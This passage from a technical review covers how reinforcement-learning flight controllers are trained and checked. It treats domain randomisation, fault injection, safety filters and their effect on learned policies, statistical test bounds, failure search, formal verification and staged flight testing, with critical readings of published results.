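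Randomisation works only if the real aircraft resembles some of the simulated ones. Designers therefore usually calibrate the simulator against the real system before they randomise it, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains. Even then, combinations of bad conditions are rare in training. If braking, delay, wind and position error vary independently, all four fall in the worst tenth of their ranges in only one episode in 10,000.

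### How much randomisation helps in flight

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of varying a drone's properties during training. They used two racing quadcopters, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. They estimated each drone's properties from manual flights, then trained policies for it with those properties varying by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% around the estimates. They also trained a general policy on ranges wide enough to include both drones. Each policy made three 12-second flights around a figure-eight track on the drone it was meant for, and the general policy flew both. The battery was full for the first flight and nearly empty for the last. The table gives the average reward in flight and in simulations with the same starting conditions.

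| Randomisation | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 8 | 99 | 13 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 95 | 72 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 90 | 71 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 74 | 63 |
| General policy | 70 | 49 | 77 | 61 |

The policies trained without randomisation scored best in simulation, but in flight they passed only 5 to 13 gates, compared with 38 to 47 for the policies trained with 10% randomisation. Choosing a controller by its simulated score would have led to the wrong choice for both drones.

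Randomisation above 10% mainly made the drones slower. Going from 10% to 30% reduced the average speed of the 3-inch drone by about 10% and that of the 5-inch drone by 19%. The slower drones were somewhat more reliable, at least in simulation, where the 5-inch drone's crash rate fell from 2.0% with no randomisation to 0.1% with 30%. The real flights can't confirm this, because three flights per policy are far too few to measure a crash rate of a few percent.

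The inspection drone shows why wide ranges lead to caution. With no variation in braking, it needs 22.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. If braking varies by 10% in training, the weakest simulated drone needs 25 metres, and if it varies by 30%, the weakest needs 32.1. A policy that can't tell which drone it is flying has to start braking 32.1 metres from the fence to stop all of them in time. Training may not produce that policy, because it maximises an average. Braking at 25 metres would stop two thirds of the drones in the wider range, and it could still score best if the penalty for crossing the fence were small.

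In principle, a policy could avoid this compromise by using recent flight data to infer how its own drone behaves. Ferede and colleagues gave their networks past states or past actions, and in another version they supplied the true properties of the simulated drone. None of these inputs clearly improved the results, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that longer training or different settings might help.

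*How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a 40-gram drone in hover. The full randomisation ranges were ±10% for mass, ±20% for inertia, motors and thrust, 1 centimetre for the centre of gravity and 15 degrees for errors in measured attitude. With a network trained without randomisation, the real drone hovered an average of 285 millimetres from its target. The average error fell to 100 millimetres with half the full ranges and 43 with the full ranges, but rose to 71 with one and a half times the full ranges. The widest ranges also made the motor commands more than twice as variable. The drone's standard PID controller, with its factory settings, had an error of 28 millimetres, lower than any of the networks.

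Unlike the racing drones, this one stayed level and stable without any randomisation. Its error was mainly vertical, which Gräfe and colleagues attribute to small errors in the modelled mass and thrust. A 28-centimetre offset is harmless in the middle of a room, but a drone hovering that far below its target could breach a minimum altitude. Gräfe and colleagues recommend randomisation ranges of 10% to 20%, which agrees fairly well with the racing results. But both teams had measured their drones carefully, and someone with a cruder simulator would need wider ranges.

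Performance can drop sharply outside the ranges used in training. Ferede and colleagues tuned some policies for a 3-inch drone and others for a 5-inch one. In simulation, each policy crashed in at least 99.8% of runs on the drone it wasn't tuned for. The quantity that represents thrust relative to weight was 14.3 for the 3-inch drone and 27.1 for the 5-inch one. With the widest variation, 30%, it reached at most 18.6 for the 3-inch drone and at least 19.0 for the 5-inch one, so the ranges didn't overlap.

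### Making rare faults common

A fault that occurs in one flight in 10,000 appears in about 10 of 100,000 training episodes, which is too few for the policy to learn much about it. If the designer injects the fault into one episode in 10, the policy gets 10,000 examples, but the fault is then 1,000 times as common in training as in real flights.

Suppose a gentle approach to the mast reduces the reward by 1 point on every flight but saves 500 points when a motor fails. At the real fault rate of 1 in 10,000, it saves an average of 0.05 points per flight, less than the 1 point it loses, so training favours the fast approach. At the training rate of 1 in 10, it saves an average of 50 points, so training favours the gentle approach. The designer may be happy with this, but it has much the same effect as raising the crash penalty for flights with a fault about a thousandfold. The distortion is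 smaller if the policy can detect the fault in time, because it can then fly fast in normal conditions and gently only when the motor fails.

Failure rates from such a simulator also need correcting. Suppose the trained policy crashes in 2,000 of the 10,000 episodes with the fault and in 9 of the 90,000 without it. The raw crash rate is 2,009 in 100,000, or about 2%. To estimate the real rate, the designer has to weight each kind of episode by how often it occurs in service:

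0.0001 × 2,000/10,000 + 0.9999 × 9/90,000 ≈ 0.00012

That is about 12 crashes in 100,000 flights, so the raw figure is roughly 170 times too high. Reweighting also changes which problem is more urgent. Almost all the simulated crashes involve the fault, but in service about 10 of the 12 would happen on flights without it.

Injecting the fault gives a much better estimate of how often the policy crashes when the fault occurs. With 10 examples, the standard error of a 20% crash rate is about 13 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 0.4. The weak point is now the assumed frequency of the fault, which simulation cannot check. If the motor actually fails in one flight in 1,000, the overall crash rate is 30 in 100,000 instead of 12.

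Training can also use the same weights, counting each faulty episode a thousandth as much and each normal one slightly more. This optimizes the policy for real-world conditions, while training still includes 10,000 faults. In the example, the policy would return to the fast approach, so a designer who wants the gentle one has to make that choice explicit in the reward.

### Worst-case wind, starting states and graded difficulty

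Random disturbances seldom come at the worst moment. If a one-second gust comes at a random time in a 100-second flight and the drone spends three seconds braking at the fence, the two overlap in about 4% of flights. Designers can instead train a second policy, the adversary, to control the wind, and reward it when the flight policy fails. Reachability analysis poses the same game between controller and disturbance, but solves it by exact calculation instead of training. The adversary's strength needs a limit, because otherwise it will blow the drone over the fence. If the adversary stops causing failures, the flight policy may be robust, or the adversary may have stopped learning.

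A related method searches a trained policy for unsafe behaviour and generates new training data from the results. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues note in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) that most work of this kind retrains policies that already perform well.

Choosing the starting states is simpler. A drone that begins every episode hovering near the middle of the site will rarely approach the fence at speed, so the designer can start some episodes 25 metres from the fence at 15 metres per second, where the drone has a sixth of a second left before it must brake. At that speed, no policy could stop the drone in time from 20 metres, so the penalty would not help the learner tell better actions from worse ones. Starts near the limits therefore have to come from the admissible set. Like injected faults, these starts also distort failure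 rates.

Training can also begin with short flights in still air and add distance, wind and faults as the policy improves. This curriculum helps with the hovering problem described earlier, because the first attempts are less likely to end in a crash. Its main risk is that the policy may forget some of its earlier skills, such as flying in calm air, if it spends the last part of training in strong wind. The final stage should therefore mix easy and hard episodes. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, dealt with a similar problem in training a safety filter for a humanoid robot by keeping old examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe movements in the training data, because the robot produced fewer of them as its policy improved.

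### Correcting the simulator with flight data

Flight data can reduce the uncertainty about an aircraft, so that randomisation has less to cover. Gräfe and colleagues measured their drone's thrust on a test rig and its motor speeds in flight. To find its inertia, they replaced the stabilising controller with fixed, unequal motor commands, let the drone rotate for about half a second, and adjusted the simulated inertia until the simulated rotation matched. On two manoeuvres not used for fitting, the model matched the drone's behaviour for about 200 milliseconds before its predictions drifted. Small errors in the position of the centre of gravity had a particularly large effect.

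Drones can still fly in the simulator for many seconds because the policy receives a new measurement at every step and corrects its errors, whereas the prediction test replayed recorded commands with no correction. A monitor's simulation of a three-second backup manoeuvre is more reliable than the replay if the manoeuvre includes feedback, but it still depends on the modelled braking strength.

Another approach keeps the simple model and learns only its error. If the model predicts braking at 5 metres per second squared and the drone achieves 4.5, the correction for that state and command is −0.5. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) describes a system that fits such corrections to flight data, retrains the policy in the corrected simulator and repeats the process, ideally within seconds and while the drone is operating. Randomisation alone is not enough, according to the paper, because nobody can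 anticipate every real condition. Flight data have a similar gap, since data from a drone that has never braked hard from 15 metres per second provide little information about how it would respond. Like Neural-Fly's adaptation, retraining in flight produces a controller that nobody has tested. Retraining between flights avoids that problem if someone repeats the tests.

*E2E-Fly* (2026) combines these methods, using measured parameters, delay compensation, randomisation and a model of sensor noise. It makes sense to measure what can be measured and randomise over the remaining uncertainty, which keeps the randomisation ranges narrow enough for the policy to fly well.

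### Training inside the safety filter

If a safety filter will be active in flight, the policy's commands reach the aircraft only through it. With f for the aircraft's dynamics and F for the filter, the next state is

x_next = f(x, F(x, u))

where u is the policy's command. A policy that trains without F has trained on a different system. It may keep trying to do things that the filter prevents, and the aircraft then flies badly even though it stays safe.

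*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained inside a safety filter can ignore safety and still perform as well, in the limit, as one trained to respect the constraints. The version of this result that Zhang and colleagues use requires a perfect filter, one that never lets the system leave the admissible set and never changes a command that would keep it there. The barrier filter for the inspection drone fails the second condition. At 30 metres from the fence, with α = 1, it makes the drone brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, although the drone could safely hold its speed for another half second. A policy trained inside that filter can learn to perform as well as the filter allows, but it can't delay the braking by that half second.

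In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested three ways of using a safety filter during training, separately and together, on a simulated Crazyflie drone. The filter searched for commands for the next 20 steps that would keep the drone within its limits despite bounded model errors and leave it in a known safe set at the end. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, but the position limits were 5% smaller than the path, so it could not follow the path exactly and stay within them.

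Filtering the policy's actions reduced violations during training to almost nothing. With a suitable weight, a penalty proportional to the square of each correction made the commands smoother and improved the return. The third change was a safe reset, which draws a random starting state and discards it if the filter can't find a safe sequence from there. This made training converge much faster and improved the final return. Using all three changes gave the best results.

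Policies trained with filtering and safe resets reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the training steps that the standard method needed. But with all three changes, each step took about five times as long, because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem, so the saving in computing time was closer to a factor of two. The safe versions also passed a return of 200 (out of a possible 250) in 2.5 times fewer steps, but probably took more computing time to do so. The number of steps matters more for a real drone or an already slow simulator. In a more detailed simulator, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step.

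The gain in final performance was modest. With the filter active in the test, the best version had an average return of 214, compared with 200 for a policy trained with neither filter nor penalty. A policy trained with only a small penalty for violations scored 210, and scores varied by about 14 within each group. Five flights per policy with a real Crazyflie gave a similar result on an easier path. Out of 375, the policy trained with the filter scored 316, the one trained with only a violation penalty scored 312, and the one trained with neither scored 264. The filter therefore improved the speed and safety of training more than it improved the finished policy. Because violations in a simulator cause no harm, safer training mainly benefits teams that train on real aircraft.

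For those real flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the filter's allowance for model error at the mean plus three standard deviations, because the measured errors included many outliers. The largest measured error was about two and a half times that allowance, so the filter's guarantee did not cover all of them.

### Whether the policy comes to depend on the filter

A filter can hide the consequences of bad commands during training. At 30 metres from the fence, the inspection drone's policy might command an acceleration of 1 or 5 metres per second squared towards it. The filter replaces either command with the same braking, so both earn the same reward as a command to brake, and the policy doesn't learn to brake by itself. If the filter later fails, the drone may accelerate into the fence. In an extreme case, Yun and colleagues' quadrotor crossed its ceiling on every flight without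 its projection layer.

In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues studied this by training 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They repeated each set-up with ten random seeds and tested every policy 100 times, with and without run-time assurance. The results below are for one learning algorithm and a monitor that simulated a backup manoeuvre.

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with assurance on | Success with assurance off |
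|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

They found that policies sometimes became dependent on assurance. Whether this happened varied with the task and even with the random seed, so a developer can't infer from one independent policy that the next training run will produce another. A penalty for interventions made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out. Across all their experiments, the policies that flew best without assurance had often been trained without it, with a simple penalty for violations.

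They also give a reason to be sceptical of claims for safe training methods. When they tried to reproduce published comparisons, they found that some researchers had given the unprotected policies a wider range of starting states, required them to learn to recover from unrecoverable events such as crashes, or tuned only their own method. Once they removed these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

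Later results from Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues show that the size of the correction penalty can matter a great deal. The table gives the average return in simulation, which measures only how well the drone followed its path.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 |
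| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a penalty of 1, the policy that performed best with the filter could hardly fly without it. A penalty of 10 barely reduced performance and, on average, removed this dependence. But a good return did not guarantee safe flight, because every group of policies still broke the limits when the researchers switched the filter off.

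Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *CBF-RL*, using a simple simulated task of moving a point past obstacles to a goal. A policy trained with a filter but no safety reward succeeded in 98.8% of tests with the filter. Without the filter, it succeeded in 38.7%, which is worse than the 51.4% for a policy trained with neither. A policy trained with both succeeded in 99.0% of tests with the filter and 92.7% without it.

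Yang and colleagues conclude that their policies internalise safety and can do without a filter in flight, but the figures support this less well than they seem to. A policy trained with the safety reward alone succeeded in 91.9% of tests, so most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the filter. Random disturbances widened the gap between training with and without the filter, to 91.7% against 87.6%. A failure rate of 7% to 8% is also a strong reason to keep the filter in flight.

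If the filter stays, the policy's dependence on it matters mainly when the filter fails or changes. *Learning When to Act* and similar work treat the override as part of the finished controller. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to work with it and avoid unnecessary overrides. A developer who later makes the filter stricter has therefore changed the policy's environment and should test the two together again. Tests with the filter off are also useful because they show how much time a backup would have if the filter failed.

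### Faults the policy never trained on

No designer can inject every fault in training, so it matters how a policy copes with new ones. Gavra and van Kampen (2024) of Delft University of Technology tested this in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, using a detailed simulation, based on flight-test data, of a small business jet, the Cessna Citation II. Their policies controlled the elevator, ailerons and rudder to follow commanded pitch and roll angles. The policies were trained only on the undamaged aircraft, at an altitude of 2,000 metres and a speed of 90 metres per second.

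Gavra and van Kampen compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a hybrid method that evolves a population of 50 policies. In each generation, the hybrid keeps the best policies, combines and mutates them, and adds a copy of a policy that learns by reinforcement from all the policies' flights. The six test faults were ice on the wings, a shift in the centre of gravity, ailerons that could move only 1 degree either way, an elevator limited to 2.5 degrees, an elevator with 30% of its normal effect, and a rudder jammed at 15 degrees.

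The best policy in the population followed its commands significantly more accurately than the ordinary policy under the first four faults. With the weakened elevator, the difference was too small to be conclusive. With the jammed rudder, the ordinary policy was about 6% more accurate, and both policies had much larger errors than under the other faults.

During training, the ailerons could move 10 degrees, and the ordinary policy learned to use large, rapid movements. When the fault limited the ailerons to 1 degree, the ordinary policy still commanded nearly 10. The evolved policy had learned nothing about broken ailerons, but it had learned to make small corrections. Because these mostly stayed within the new limit, its tracking error was 45% lower.

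The comparison favours the evolved policies in two ways. The population of 50 had five times as much training data as the ordinary policy. More importantly, the researchers picked the best member of the population for each fault after testing. An aircraft with a damaged elevator would have to make that choice in flight, and Gavra and van Kampen leave a method for this to future work. The study measured tracking accuracy rather than how often the aircraft left its safe flight envelope. It is evidence that some policies tolerate some unseen faults, but it included no policies trained with injected faults, so it can't show whether fault injection would have worked better.

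At 150 metres per second, where the control surfaces are more powerful, the ordinary policy's error was 35% higher than in normal conditions, while the evolved policies' error did not rise. In thin air at 10,000 metres, error rose by 60% for the best policy from the population of 50 and by 31% for the ordinary one. Sensor noise and a three-second vertical gust of 4.6 metres per second made little difference.

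The ordinary policy's rapid movements are also an example of a policy exploiting its simulator. The simulated aircraft damped them out, so they barely affected its motion and did not reduce the policy's reward. Real actuators might not follow such commands, and the aircraft would behave differently from the simulation. Randomising the mass or the wind would not necessarily remove this flaw, because every version of the simulator would share it. The designer has to model the actuators more realistically or penalise abrupt commands. Gavra and van Kampen penalised differences between successive commands, which made the ordinary policy much smoother.

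## Testing and verifying the trained controller

Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the developer can start collecting evidence about it, beginning with the cheapest tests. Large numbers of simulated flights are used to estimate how often the policy fails in the simulator, and a targeted search looks for conditions that make it fail. Formal verification can prove that a mathematical model of the aircraft and its policy stays within a limit whenever it starts from one of a stated set of states. Hardware-in-the-loop tests run the policy on the real flight computer, connected to a simulated aircraft, and can reveal problems with timing and interfaces. Flight tests come last, in stages of increasing risk, and only they can show how the real aircraft differs from the models used in the earlier work.

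### What a clean run of simulated flights can show

Suppose the inspection drone makes n simulated flights and never crosses its fence. If it really crosses the fence on a share p of flights, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

where 3 is roughly −ln 0.05. This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time.

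Ten thousand clean episodes support a claim of at most 3 violations in 10,000 flights. A claim of at most one in a million needs about three million clean episodes, which is almost a year of flying at ten seconds each. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time would finish in a little over eight hours, while a real drone making 20 flights a day would need about 400 years. With n episodes, one failure raises the upper bound on the violation rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and five failures raise it to about 10.5/n.

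Published tests are usually much smaller than this. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 1,000 episodes per test set, including a set with a fluttering control surface, a fault that was not in the training. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) also uses 1,000 trials per configuration. With no failures, 1,000 trials would support a claim that the failure rate is at most 3 in 1,000. The 10,000 clean flights that Yun and colleagues made under their ceiling were split evenly among ten policies, so testing alone gives each policy the same bound of 3 in 1,000.

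The formula requires independent trials. If the simulator runs each of only 100 wind patterns 100 times with tiny changes, a failure that depends on the wind has only about 100 chances to appear. The bound is then closer to 3% than to 3 in 10,000. Reusing scenarios is fine for comparing controllers, as in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026), which tests three controllers under identical conditions. The paper describes these tests as paired comparisons, not independent flights.

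Even with independent trials, the bound applies only to flights in the simulator. Suppose the real drone loses satellite navigation on one flight in 1,000 and then always crosses the fence, but the simulator never interrupts the signal. Three million simulated episodes without a crossing would support a crossing rate below one in a million, while the real rate would be at least 1,000 times higher. Running more episodes would tighten the bound but not correct this error, because the simulator would still omit the signal loss.

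### Searching for failures

The simplest way to search for failures is to make one disturbance stronger until the controller fails. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) automates this for wind and payload. In its payload test, a non-adaptive controller performed much worse as the load increased, while two adaptive controllers kept high success rates. Such a test helps the developer set an operating limit, but it can miss failures that occur only when several conditions are combined.

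An adaptive search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. For example, it might find that a gust 40 metres from the fence leaves the inspection drone 6 metres of clearance, and that the same gust at 30 metres leaves only 2. It would then try gusts close to the moment of braking, until one pushes the drone across the fence. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) says that adaptive stress testing treats the search as a sequence of decisions and designs disturbances that drive the system towards failure. The paper looks for failures in which errors in the sensor data seriously degrade the mission but are too ordinary for the aircraft's integrity monitor to reject.

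Full simulations are slow, so *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) uses a neural network to predict how close a drone will come to the obstacles in a proposed test. Only the tests that look dangerous go to the full simulator. The method describes obstacles relative to the flight path, so a network trained on one mission also works for others. With this method, 42% of tests were critical, compared with about 10% for constrained random layouts.

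The drone was no more dangerous in the second case. The 42% measures how well the search found failures, and even the 10% is a failure rate only for obstacles that the random generator would produce. To estimate a rate in service, the developer has to reweight the results by how often the tested conditions occur in real flights, as with injected faults. Accelerated evaluation methods are meant for such estimates, but an adaptive search usually isn't, because it changes its choice of tests after every result. It may also use all its tests on the first weakness it finds and miss another region where the policy fails.

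The number of failures found can also be misleading. The surrogate method produced very different obstacle layouts, but these did not consistently lead to very different flight paths, so 50 failures might have a single cause. As with a trained adversary, finding no failures may only mean that the search is weak.

### The Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process

Someone still has to decide which disturbances to test. In work funded by the US Army, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) propose a sequence of steps for this in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*. The developer writes requirements, builds the simulator, defines rewards and safety requirements, and trains the policy. The next steps are to evaluate the policy, compare it with policies from other training algorithms and integrate the chosen one into the aircraft. Experience in use leads to new requirements.

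The hazard analysis behind the tests is a version of STPA, the method used for Have Leash. Ordinary STPA examines each command between the components of a system, but an end-to-end policy has no separate components for navigation or obstacle avoidance. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the mission into phases and tests the whole policy in each one. For a simulated delivery drone in a forest, the phases were take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.

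For obstacle avoidance, the analysts listed four unsafe actions: not avoiding an obstacle, swerving when there is none, reacting too late and reacting too weakly. They then looked for conditions that could cause these actions. The proposed tests include sensor noise and delay, a partly blocked view, slow actuators, fog, moving obstacles and wind of up to 40 miles per hour.

The published results cover wind and obstacle types, with 20 episodes per condition. The table shows the results for a single tree and the upper bound that so few episodes allow.

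| Wind (m/s) | Successful episodes out of 20 | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14% |
| 2.25 | 20 | 14% |
| 4.5 | 19 | 22% |
| 9 | 11 | 65% |
| 18 | 8 | 78% |

The tests exposed a weakness in strong wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues also conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, but 20 episodes are too few to support that. At 4.5 metres per second the drone failed once, and the results are compatible with a failure rate of one flight in five. Even in still air, where every episode counted as a success, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. The 2025 slides, however, describe the baseline flights as keeping the minimum separation. A claim of 1 failure in 1,000 at each of the five wind levels would need 15,000 episodes in total without a failure.

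Testing disturbances in combination takes far more episodes than testing them one at a time. Five kinds of disturbance at six levels each give 7,776 combinations, or about 156,000 episodes at 20 per combination. But skipping these tests is risky. In drone-landing tests, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) found that combined disturbances increased failure rates by up to 60% for policies without suitable training.

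The team acknowledges most of the method's limits. People have to choose the mission phases, and the analysis finds correlations between conditions and failures without explaining why the network fails. Perturbation tests can miss rare cases, and the results depend on the simulator. The process is a sensible way to choose tests, but its results would be more informative with many more episodes in each condition.

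### Proving properties of the closed loop

Formal verification covers every state in a stated region rather than a sample of them. A solver can check the network in isolation, for example by proving that the network always commands braking within 20 metres of the fence. But proving that the drone stops in time requires analysing the closed loop, in which the network's command changes the drone's state and the new state determines the next command.

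One way to verify a trained controller is to calculate a reachable tube. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, define the forward tube as all the states the aircraft can reach under its policy from a set of starting states within a given time. If the tube contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe for that period. Otherwise, they calculate a backward tube, the states from which the policy leads to an unsafe state, and remove these from the permitted starting states. They estimate a bound on the model's error from flight data and assume the error always takes its worst value within that bound.

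Suppose the inspection drone's policy always brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared, and the drone starts 24 to 30 metres from the fence at 14 to 15 metres per second. From 24 metres at 15 metres per second, it needs 25 metres to stop, so the forward tube extends a metre past the fence. The backward tube contains every state in which the drone is closer to the fence than its stopping distance, which is v²/9 metres at a speed of v metres per second. If those states are excluded from the starting set, the drone can still start from 25 metres or more at 15 metres per second, and from any distance in the range at 14. The state at 24 metres and 15 metres per second is in the admissible set, because full braking would stop the drone in 22.5 metres, but this policy doesn't brake hard enough.

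For most networks, exact tubes are too hard to calculate, so the software calculates a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the policy is safe. If it contains any, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft might never reach that part of the set. The excess can also grow quickly. For example, the smallest upright box that contains a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. If the software replaces the square with that box and repeats the turn and replacement until it has done them ten times, the calculated area grows about 1,000-fold, while the true area stays the same.

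### What the spacecraft study proved

Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, tried several methods on a spacecraft that has to dock with another in two dimensions. The state has only four variables, two for position and two for velocity.

Their main proof used k-induction. Ordinary induction proves that something is always true by showing that if it holds at one step, it holds at the next. With k-induction, the argument may cover k steps at a time. This helps when a spacecraft briefly moves the wrong way before it turns round. Mandal and colleagues set out to prove that, from any state in the region, some number of steps k later at least one of these has fallen by a minimum amount:

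- the distance to the target, |x| + |y|
- the speed, |vₓ| + |v_y|

Speed can't fall for ever, so the spacecraft must eventually move towards its target.

The solver proved this for positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. The team started with 25 regions and split the difficult ones until there were 71. The number of steps needed ranged from 1 to 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds to check, and the slowest took 72 minutes.

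The team had to change the controller to get these results. The original network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and for many regions the solver found counterexamples at every k tested. They reduced each layer to 20 neurons, which cut the number of adjustable values from roughly 68,000 to about 560. They also chose a simpler activation function, removed some of the network's inputs and changed the reward so that the spacecraft flew more directly towards its target.

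The proof doesn't show that the spacecraft docks. It would also have to show that a spacecraft moving towards the target keeps getting closer, which Mandal and colleagues left for later. This proof also doesn't cover the speed limit, which was the safety requirement.

Neural Lyapunov barrier certificates did establish both safety and arrival. The method trains a second network, V, together with the controller. V gives every state a number, and a solver has to prove that:

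- V is at most β in every starting state
- V is at least α, which is greater than β, in every unsafe state
- from any state outside the goal where V is at most β, V falls by at least ε at the next step
- V is never below some number γ

V never rises from β to α, so the spacecraft can't reach an unsafe state. V also can't fall below γ, so it can't keep falling forever and the spacecraft must reach the goal. If β = 1, γ = 0 and ε = 0.01, it gets there within about 100 steps. When the solver finds a state that violates a condition, the developer adds it to the training data with extra weight, retrains both networks and checks again.

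The other approaches failed. For forward tubes, the team couldn't find a sequence of sets that ended inside the goal, and for backward tubes it was hard to make each earlier set large enough. The team also divided the states into cells and built a graph of which cells the spacecraft could reach from each one. If one state in cell A leads to cell B, and a different state in B leads to C, the graph contains a route from A to C even if no spacecraft could fly it. As a result, every cell had a route out of the region, and smaller cells didn't solve the problem. Polar coordinates failed because they made the equations of motion too complicated for the tools.

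### How large a controller the tools can handle

By July 2026, verification tools could handle a full quadrotor model under favourable conditions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of such tools on shared problems. The table includes results from this comparison for one tool, CORA.

| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Result |
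|---|---|---|---|
| Docking, Mandal and colleagues | 4 | 2 of 20 | Eventual movement towards target proved |
| Docking, Sasaki and colleagues | 4 | 2 of 256 | Unresolved after 95 seconds |
| Attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues | 6 | 3 of 64 | Verified in 5 seconds |
| Quadrotor, Sasaki and colleagues | 12 | 3 of 64 | Verified in 33 seconds |

The quadrotor's network is larger than the 5,252-value hovering policy described at the start, so network size no longer rules out verification for a simple task. Papers that introduce new methods often use smaller networks. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) uses a controller with two layers of 8 neurons for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, and *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses two layers of 32 for a six-variable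 model.

However, the quadrotor result covers very little of the aircraft's possible flying. The drone starts exactly level and not rotating, within 0.4 metres of a reference point along each axis and moving at no more than 0.4 metres per second in each direction. It must climb about a metre and settle there within five seconds, with no wind. To cover velocities of up to 4 metres per second in each direction, the developer would need to verify 1,000 boxes of starting states of the same size, which would take about nine hours of computing if each took 33 seconds. Also dividing each of the three angles and three rotation rates into ten intervals would multiply the computing time by a million, to roughly 1,000 years on one machine.

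The docking problem was harder even though it had only four state variables. Its starting region was 36 metres wide and the proof had to cover 40 seconds. Simulated flights looked stable, but the calculated set of possible states grew too large to be useful. Verification can also show that a controller fails. For a simple aeroplane with 12 state variables, CORA found a flight that broke the limits.

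*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compared six tools on versions of these problems that advance in fixed time steps. None of the tools certified the quadrotor or the docking controller, although the paper's new tool, CLIPPER, handled 10 of the 12 problems. Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle. Using fixed steps also changes how the modelled aircraft behaves. With steps of 0.1 seconds and the simple stepping rule used in these problems, the inspection drone takes 23.25 metres to stop, compared with 22.5 metres in a continuous model.

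A proof covers only the states for which it was made. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) tested a learned barrier function on a simulated quadrotor from 576 starting positions. With an additional check and an emergency brake, neither of them certified, the quadrotor never collided, though in one run it left the verified region for seven steps. With only the barrier function and its optimiser, it collided in 5 runs, by at most 6.6 centimetres.

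### Testing the assembled system

If the aircraft will fly with a run-time monitor, the developer has to test the policy and the monitor together. Zubyk did this in a 2026 master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control*, using simulated flights between waypoints, with and without disturbances. The thesis examined how monitoring affected compliance with safety limits, mission success and computing load. Its abstract reports trade-offs between autonomous performance and assurance but gives no figures.

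These measures should be considered together, because an overcautious monitor can achieve full compliance but complete no missions, while one that simulates a long backup manoeuvre might be safe and permissive but take too long to run. If the policy issues 100 commands a second, the flight computer has 10 milliseconds per cycle to estimate the state, run the policy and check the command.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulator sends artificial sensor readings to the real flight computer and receives its commands. If a cycle sometimes takes 12 milliseconds on that computer, the test can expose late commands that a desktop simulation would miss. It can also reveal swapped axes, lost messages and errors from lower numerical precision. The flight computer runs in real time, so three thousand ten-second episodes take more than eight hours. If none of them fails, they support a claim of at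 most 1 failure in 1,000 episodes. The aircraft's motion is still simulated, so these tests can't correct a wrong model of its brakes.

### Staged flight tests

Early flights should be set up so that a failure does no harm. The inspection drone might first fly in a netted area, then over empty ground with a safety pilot and a virtual fence 40 metres inside the real boundary. Speed, wind and payload can increase once results at the previous stage match predictions. A new monitor can also start by only recording what it would have done, as NASA's did. Shield AI (2025) describes a similar progression for its run-time assurance system, from design through simulation to flight tests, but this is a company's account of its own product.

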